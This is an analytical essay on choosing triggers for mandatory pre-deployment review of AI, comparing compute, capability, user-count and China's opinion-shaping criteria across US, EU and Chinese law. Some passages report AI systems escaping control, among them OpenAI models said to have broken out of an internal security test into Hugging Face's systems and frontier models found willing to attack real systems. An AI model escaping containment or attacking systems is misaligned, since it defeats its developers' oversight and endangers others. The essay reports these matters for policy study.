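# Which property of an AI system should trigger mandatory pre-deployment review

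## What a review trigger is and what it must do

Pre-deployment review is an examination that an AI system must undergo before it goes into use. Governments have long required something similar for medicines and aircraft. AI is harder to review this way because the term covers spam filters, translation tools and the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and no authority could examine all of them or would have much reason to. A law that mandates review therefore has to select systems by a property that a developer or an official can check. This property is the trigger. The legal duty applies once a system, or the company that built it, has the property.

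Most triggers take the form of a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and put whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. The report gives examples from other fields. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union have extra duties under its Digital Services Act. Assets and user numbers are easily measured proxies for potential harm, and much of the dispute over AI triggers is about which proxy to trust.

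### Trigger, review and remedy

The trigger determines which systems the law covers, the review determines what examiners then check, and the remedy determines what happens if the result is bad. These need to be decided separately, but people who argue about AI regulation often conflate them and mistake an objection to one for an objection to another.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, meaning the most capable general models of their time. The bill applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom criticised that trigger because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law about the largest ones "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, whose enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California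 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at the same 10^26 operations.

The rest of the law changed most. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, with civil penalties for breaches. If a developer's own risk assessment came out badly, the developer would have to publish a summary of it, but the statute gives no official the power to hold the model back. Two laws with nearly the same trigger can therefore differ greatly in what they do, and a crude property may be good enough to trigger a light duty but much too crude to trigger a burdensome one.

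### How strong a review can be

Reviews differ mainly in who judges the system. The weakest form is notification, in which the developer tells an authority or the public that the system exists and supplies certain facts about it. Self-assessment goes further by requiring the developer to test the system and record the results. In outside assessment, someone independent of the developer does the testing or checks it. The strongest form is official approval, which an authority must give before the system can be used.

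China requires something close to official approval. A public generative AI service that can shape opinion needs a security self-assessment and a filing that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts. The EU requires developers to evaluate models in the AI Act's top class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but they may do so internally. The United States has no federal requirement. California requires notification at or before release, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their own risk assessments.

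Other US states are following California. New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as checks on whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty begins in January 2028. Because the audit covers the company once a year, a developer could release a model between audits without any outsider having examined it. The Illinois rule is therefore not pre-deployment review in the strict sense.

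According to CSIS, early versions of the New York bill and a mid-2025 version of SB 53 required outside assessment, but legislators removed the requirement from both. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", but industry objected that the commitment went beyond the AI Act.

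Much of the review in the United States is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, has agreements with five companies for testing before release. In September, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). These arrangements may produce better testing than some statutes do, but developers can decline to take part. A mandatory trigger exists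 to cover those who would. Three proposals are now before Congress, one of which would require approval before release, but none is law.

### Which harm, and which moment

A trigger is good or bad only relative to some harm. In US state law that harm is "catastrophic risk", and the definition in SB 53 is narrower than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that what a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

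- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Earlier US bills set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths. New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill have since adopted California's figure of 50.

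The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates over millions of small interactions, such as biased hiring decisions or a slow shift in what voters believe. European law is broader. The AI Act's "serious incidents" include one person's death, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment, and the code of practice adds large-scale manipulation to the risks that developers must manage. A legislator worried about manipulation may reasonably choose a different trigger from one worried about biological weapons.

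A review trigger must also specify when review has to be complete. Deployment can mean public release, when outsiders get access to a model, or internal use, when only the developer's own staff and systems run it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Its duty to publish a report therefore arises at release. For internal use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

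That arrangement only loosely matches the statute's own definition of risk, which expressly covers development and storage. A model can evade control or attack a computer network before it has any customers, and review that begins at release comes too late for those cases. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

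### Five tests for a trigger

First, the trigger has to track the harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law: a legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use headcount or revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability can use test results for that ability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A definition built on nested proxies can gradually stop serving its purpose, especially when the technology changes and the statute does not.

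Second, somebody must be able to determine the property early enough. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, only once there is a model to test. Downstream impact becomes measurable only after deployment, which nearly disqualifies it as a trigger for pre-deployment review, since it could trigger a review of the next version but not of the first. Determining the property late also limits what the law can demand, because a developer who learns of its duties after training cannot go back and handle the training data differently.

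The third test is whether people other than the developer can verify the property. This depends partly on agreement about how to measure it and partly on access. Outsiders can rerun a capability evaluation if they can use the model, but checking training compute may require monitoring the computers, and outsiders may be unable to see the size of a training dataset. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning. It let companies decide whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

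California has written versions of the second and third tests into law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the statute's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

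Fourth, the trigger should be hard to game. Under Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A developer who knows the threshold has a reason to stay just under it. That is harmless, even welcome, if the easiest way to do so also makes the system less dangerous. But the trigger fails if the developer can stay under the threshold by rearranging the paperwork or the training process and still end up with an equally dangerous system.

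Last, the trigger should spare harmless systems. Review costs money and delays products, and small developers are least able to absorb either. The California legislature raised this concern in its SB 53 findings, which refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

These tests conflict. The quantities a developer knows earliest, such as a computing budget, tend to be the least directly related to harm, while those most directly related to it tend to be available late or hard to agree on how to measure. Choosing a trigger means deciding which failures to tolerate, which depends on what happens to the systems it selects.

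### Filters and verdicts

A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous system (a false negative) or by selecting a harmless one (a false positive). Suppose developers release 1,000 systems in a year, 5 of which are dangerous, and a trigger selects 50 systems, including 4 of the dangerous ones. That leaves 1 false negative and 46 false positives.

Whether this is a good result depends on what happens to the selected systems. If selection alone keeps a system off the market, the trigger acts as a verdict, and 46 harmless products are lost needlessly. If selection leads to a two-week test, the trigger acts as a filter, a quick first test that decides which systems get a longer second one. The false positives then take 92 weeks of testing, which a modest team could divide among its members, and an accurate second test would release all 46. The missed system goes on sale in both cases, because only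 selected systems are blocked or tested further. So a filter should err on the side of selecting too many systems, up to the capacity of whoever does the testing, while a verdict needs to avoid both false positives and misses.

Older laws contain both kinds of threshold. The US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, is a verdict. The Clean Air Act's threshold of 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, is a filter, because a facility above it has to go through a permit process. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an initial filter.

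Drafting can also shift the balance between the two errors. Joining two criteria with "or" selects more systems than joining them with "and", so it produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that were above the compute threshold or were expected to perform comparably to models above it, which would have included efficient models trained with less compute. The final bill covered only models above both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, which would have excluded cheap ones. The EU's compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since the European Commission can designate models below it.

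### The candidate properties

Six properties have serious support as triggers, in law or in argument.

- Capacity to shape public opinion, the Chinese trigger, concerns what a service could do to public debate and collective action.
- Number of users is a count of the people or businesses that rely on a system.
- Domain of use is the field in which somebody puts the system to work, such as hiring, education or criminal justice.
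- Training compute has its main legal lines at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in US state law.
- Assessed dangerous capabilities are the results of testing for abilities that could enable catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack or escaping control.
- Size of the developer, measured by revenue or spending, is a property of the company and would apply whatever system the company built.

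Legislators can combine them. SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of those carry the heavier duties. The June executive order relies on capability alone. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can ask the government whether theirs is one.

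## Capacity to shape public opinion, the Chinese trigger

China requires a security assessment and filing for AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This covers services that people could use to air views in public, or that could move many people to act. The model's size, cost and technical abilities don't matter. Regulators wrote the phrase for news sites and social media, years before chatbots, and it still fits those services better than it fits AI.

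### From news sites to chatbots

An early version of the phrase is in the 2017 rules on new technology in online news, which DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, translated as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). The rules required a news provider adding a function with "social mobilization capabilities" to assess it and then ask the CAC or its provincial office for an official assessment, which had to be finished within 45 working days. If officials found a hazard, the provider could not use the function until it had fixed the problem.

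A year later the CAC extended the idea from news to internet services in general. The 2018 provisions, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) reproduces in full, define the trigger in two parts, neither of which sets a numerical threshold. The first part lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. The second covers any other service that offers a channel for public opinion or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

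Five events require such a provider to assess itself. It must submit a report before launching a service or function of this kind, and before putting new technology online that greatly changes the service's influence on opinion. It has 30 working days to report after the other three events, which are a marked rise in users (the provisions give no figure), the spread of unlawful information that existing safeguards failed to stop, and a written demand from officials. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, attributed the inclusion of new technology to the government's fear of shocks it had not prepared for.

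In March 2022, new rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see in a feed, added a second duty for providers with opinion-shaping capacity. They had to file details in a national registry as well as assess security. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning generated or altered text, sound and images, repeated both duties. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), explains that these rules also extended the filing duty to companies that only supply the technology.

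In April 2023, after ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors appeared, the CAC released a first draft on generative AI that would have dropped the distinction between services that shape opinion and services that don't. Article 6 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have required a security assessment before any generative product was offered to the public. In the final version, released in July, Article 17 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits this duty to services with public opinion properties or mobilization capacity. The Library of Congress (2023) also recorded this change. The final text exempts research, development and use that involve no service to the public in mainland China. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory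 approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, attribute the narrower scope to comments the CAC received on the draft.

### How a filing became a gate

Article 17 relies on the deadlines in the two older sets of rules, which differ. Under the 2018 provisions, the provider must submit an assessment report before launch, but it may do the assessment itself, and officials ordinarily review the report on paper. Under the 2022 rules, the provider must complete the algorithm filing within ten working days after the service starts. Article 17 does not explicitly require an official's consent before launch, so, read literally, the law lets a company assess its chatbot, submit the report, launch, and then file.

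In practice, the process was different. The most detailed account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers said that the original algorithm filing continued, largely as a formality, but that the CAC had also set up a much more demanding "large model" filing for generative AI, which included direct testing of the model before launch. Official documents did not use that name, and the only public hint of a separate system was that the CAC published the results in a different place. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

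Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's view. If officials can test a model before launch and send it back for more training as often as they like, the company needs their approval, even if the procedure is called registration. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time.

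The formal penalties are comparatively mild. The April 2023 draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final measures dropped them and rely on penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The filing requirement also doesn't keep every product that breaks the rules off the market. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 such AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026). Some of them may well have had a filing, but given the number, a great deal of control probably still happens after launch.

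### The steps of the review

Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on details, and the procedure kept changing. In outline, a company with a new public chatbot goes through these steps:

1. It makes the ordinary algorithm filing.
2. It applies for the large-model filing through the CAC office of its province. The application includes a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow in labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
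3. It opens test accounts for the provincial office. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the model. If the answers displease them, the company retrains it and they test again.
4. The central CAC decides whether to accept the filing. Some lawyers said that provincial offices run their own tests, others that they only forward the papers to Beijing.
5. The provincial office announces the accepted service, and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The company must then show the model's name and filing number in the product.

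Officials do not publish what they ask in step 3. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other content control to come first.

Products that only call a model someone else has already filed need just a registration with the local office. Without this lighter route, every small app built on a large company's chatbot would have to go through the full filing procedure. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models.

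The number of filings has grown quickly since. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 748 services, 446 of them new that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026), lists a total of 1,245 as of 31 October 2026, along with 955 registered apps and functions. Full filings therefore grew by about 50 a month in 2026. The CAC does not publish how many applications it has turned back.

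Such totals are possible only because officials read the trigger broadly, in practice taking "public opinion properties" to mean roughly "open to the public", whether or not anyone would use the product to discuss politics. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had applied it even to some products meant only for business customers. The 133 services added in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones. In November Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence, the assistant built into its devices, to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with the business outlet Yicai's report on the new filings (2026). Such an assistant has little in common with the forums and chat rooms on the 2018 list.

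### What the safety standard tests

The self-assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, so a company seeking acceptance has good reason to treat it as binding.

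An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as breach of copyright or trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive uses such as medical information.

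The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
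| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The third bank prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse to answer. It must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A model would therefore fail if it declined every political question, or if it often answered them in forbidden ways.

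The provider must test its training data separately. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, of which 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least 10 per cent of all the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

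These pass marks suggest that the drafters wanted to keep the general tone of millions of conversations within bounds. A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 probing questions and still pass. The 90 per cent threshold applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. The less political risks need only 20 questions each, so one of them may make up 1 per cent of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed every question on that risk would lose only about ten answers in a sample of 1,000. Such a test would be poorly suited to detecting help with a biological weapon, where a single complete answer could be catastrophic.

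No item on the list names chemical or biological weapons, cyberattack or escape from human control, though the items on terrorism and national security might cover some requests for dangerous instructions. An earlier version, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or making chemical or biological weapons. But that clause was in chapter 4, and the required safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so the assessment did not test for these risks. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the clause.

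### The regulators' case

The Chinese trigger is censorship, and Western commentary tends to treat it only as that. There is also an argument for it, and parts of that argument do not depend on the politics.

Chinese internet rules treat disorder as something that spreads by communication. The 2018 provisions aim to protect national security, social order and the public interest, and they require a provider to assess, among other things, "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". On this view, a grievance that people hold separately does little harm to public order, but it becomes dangerous when they learn that others share it and somebody tells them what to do about it. Both steps need a channel to the masses, so harm to social order starts at the channel, and a regulator can still prevent it there.

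Generative AI strengthens the case for early review. Moderators on a social network can remove a false rumour for everybody by deleting it once, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in a private conversation. There is no single post to delete, and a fault in the model recurs across all its conversations, so a regulator who wants control has to obtain it before launch. Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in July 2026 that approval, which a proposed rule would require for all internet information services, keeps providers from entering the market already sick (*New Draft Measures on Online AI and Protection of Minors Open for Comment*, 2026).

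People who don't share Beijing's idea of order can still worry about a single system talking privately to much of an electorate. The trigger also has merits as a legal device. A company knows before training a model whether it intends to offer the model to the public, and an official can check whether the model is public by opening the app. The trigger is hard to evade because a company cannot reach a mass audience in secret. Most research and factory software falls outside it. Training compute, at the least, is harder for an official to check.

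The main objection is that reviewing a service's influence on opinion means reviewing speech, and the officials who decide which influence is harmful work for a government with an interest in the answer. The standard lists harm to the national image alongside incitement to terrorism. A country that protects political speech could adopt the trigger's broad coverage of services offered to the public, but its examiners would have to assess something other than influence on opinion.

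### Can anyone measure the capacity?

The 2018 definition is not workable as written because it depends on a service's capacity to shape public opinion but gives no scale or threshold for that capacity. Officials instead check whether the public can use the service. This is easier to determine, but it does not distinguish a chatbot that can change minds from one that can't. The safety standard doesn't either, because it counts forbidden content and does not measure whether anyone believes it.

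Researchers can measure persuasion, however. The biggest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those the model had tried to persuade with a control group. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

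Persuasiveness rose only modestly with model size, by about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text, mattered more and raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. The instructions given to the model raised it by up to 27 per cent, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably built on the same base model, differed by 3.5 points, more than the study's estimate for a hundredfold increase in compute.

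The researchers paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies at each turn. The pair persuaded people at least as well as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took less than 10^24 operations, under a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. If mass persuasion is the harm, a compute trigger would miss systems like this, so China has good reason not to rely on compute.

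An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then showed the messages to 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large, and this advantage disappeared after controlling for whether a message was coherent and on topic.

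People are harder to persuade about elections because they have usually heard the arguments already. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects on opposition voters were around 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants).

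I would not use these experiments to forecast elections. Participants agreed to a political conversation, which most chatbot users never ask for, and part of the effect fades within weeks. The newest models in the British experiments date from early 2025, so the modest gain in persuasion from scale might not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026. Still, the experiments establish that conversation with a model changes political attitudes, and that the size of the change varies between systems.

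They also show that this quantity would be an awkward legal trigger, because measuring it takes many participants. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and a regulator wants the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference from a reference model. Each new model would need about 2,450 participants. At 50 filings a month, China would have to recruit more than 120,000 people every month.

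The result could also go out of date the day after the test. Post-training and instructions increased persuasiveness most, and a company can change both without building a new model. The Chinese standard requires a new in-house assessment after important updates, but an operator who rewrites a chatbot's hidden instructions to favour a candidate may not consider that an important update. The existing tests might catch a side effect, because in the British study the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and false information is on the list of 31 risks.

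### What the trigger leaves out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts anything that a company, university or research institute develops or uses without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could train a model that can break into computer networks and run it internally for a year without meeting the trigger. It could also sell the model to industrial clients, unless officials interpret "public" to include them. Bit Wise suggested that companies might turn to business customers for this reason, or launch abroad while waiting for a decision in China.

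Covering only systems that serve the public is sensible for a law about public opinion, because a system without an audience cannot sway one, but it leaves out some of the most important cases for catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Mastering Artificial Intelligence, the Thousand-Li Horse*, the *People's Daily* commentator Meng (2026) treated the incident as evidence that governance had fallen behind the technology. An identical test in a Chinese laboratory would have needed no filing, because the models were not serving the public.

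Chinese regulators are aware that AI could escape human control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024 already described AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 edition added preventing loss of control as a principle. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, released the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. The preface of this edition warns that models have begun to show self-accelerating improvement that may outrun human foresight and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

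According to Zheng (2026), in *Preventing AI "Loss of Control"*, the new framework grades a system's risk by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Level of intelligence comes close to a capability criterion, but the framework is guidance, and no filing yet depends on the grade.

Rules on agents have gone somewhat further. In May, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Meng also mentions that the authorities have commissioned a mandatory national standard on the safety of agent applications. That would carry more legal weight than the recommended standard for chatbots.

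Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has called for something close to a second trigger. Hu argued in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI Boundary-Crossing Warning* (2026) that risk is moving from what models say to what they do. The institute's tests found that some frontier models would attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu wants the state to base its level of oversight on a model's capability and potential harm, and wants highly autonomous models to be independently tested before release. Major updates, new tools and wider permissions would each require a new assessment.

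On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, announced that it was speeding up AI legislation, with safety standards for the whole life of a system (Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026)). It did not specify in the announcement which property would bring a system under those standards. Meanwhile, the CAC's July 2026 draft revision of the basic 2000 regulation on internet information services would put the existing duty to assess services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" into a higher level of law than the AI measures.

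## Number of users

Unlike China's opinion trigger, which covers services the public can use, a user threshold depends on how many people use a service. A statute can state this threshold as a number. China has applied one to AI companions since July 2026, and in August the EU used its own to bring ChatGPT under stricter rules.

### Why reach might matter

The basic argument for this trigger is that a product's total harm is its average harm per user multiplied by its number of users. Suppose a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, so that one user in a million comes to serious harm each month. That is one case in about eight years if the chatbot has 10,000 users, and 50 cases a month if it has 50 million. An examiner with time to review only one of these products should review the larger, even if the smaller is a good deal worse per user.

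Some harms occur only when an AI system is widely used. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day. Bommasani and colleagues consider impact-based thresholds appropriate for laws aimed at large-scale disruption or harm from wide adoption.

Regulators also often have the count already. The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines and online platforms to publish their average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September 2026. A service of that size can pay for a review more easily than a start-up.

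Even a company that can afford an assessment may drop a feature instead. When China's rules on AI companions took effect, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen shut down a feature that let users build their own AI agents. Tencent had dropped a similar feature from Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. These large companies could presumably have afforded an assessment, but they may have decided that the feature wasn't worth the expense.

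### Europe's two numbers

Under the DSA, the European Commission can designate a service as a "very large" platform or search engine once it passes 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under these rules, which now cover 28 services.

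ChatGPT has been public since 2022, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the obligations that follow from its designation under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will also face independent audits and that outside researchers will be able to request data.

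Counting users caused little of the delay. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports a rise from 11.2 million in October 2024 to an average of 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025. Given that growth, the figure for March alone was probably above 45 million. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reports that OpenAI published an average of 120.4 million in October 2025. The Commission acted ten months after OpenAI published that figure.

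During those months the dispute was over whether ChatGPT was the kind of service to which the DSA's user threshold applies. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) framed the legal question as whether a service that composes answers, rather than returning links, is an "online search engine". According to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026), the Commission was still considering this in April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users. A user threshold therefore needs a definition of the product as well as a number, and a new kind of product may not fit the definition.

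A user threshold also needs a rule about which users count. OpenAI's figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search feature, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people know ChatGPT as a chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. They think it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Even without that designation, OpenAI might have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine.

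The DSA comes closer to pre-deployment review once a service has been designated. Article 34 requires a designated service to assess its risks before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The company does this assessment itself and does not have to wait for official approval.

The EU AI Act uses a much lower number, 10,000 registered business users. Once a developer has made a model available to at least that many, the Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market. Under Annex XIII, this reach is one of the criteria the Commission can use to place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the compute threshold. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion with no set threshold. Passing 10,000 business users creates no duty by itself, but it gives the Commission a reason to designate the model. The measure is crude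 because a bank and a two-person shop each count as one business.

### China's line for AI companions

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" began as a draft in December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms, a marked expansion from the earlier focus on content. The CAC and four other bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or teaching tools unless these do the same.

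Article 22, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, requires a provider to assess its service and report to the provincial CAC office on several occasions, including when it launches the service, changes it greatly through new technology, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The user figures are the same as in the December draft. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats the launch assessment as due before launch. The translated article does not explicitly set that deadline, but app stores must check a service's assessment and can refuse to list the app, so in practice most providers will need it by then.

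The user threshold therefore leads to a second examination, which can use evidence that did not exist at the first. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, how the provider handles people in extreme distress, and what users complain about, and a provider can only guess most of this before launch.

Enforcement is fairly light. Provincial offices check the reports on paper once a year and can inspect a provider that skipped the assessment. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a breach has harmed someone's life or health. The power to order a service to stop is a more serious threat to a company with millions of users.

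### A US draft with 25 million users

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has written a model federal statute with a user threshold. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* sets the threshold at 25 million monthly users in the United States for developers whose products minors might foreseeably use. The count is averaged over the preceding twelve months and added up across similar products and affiliated companies.

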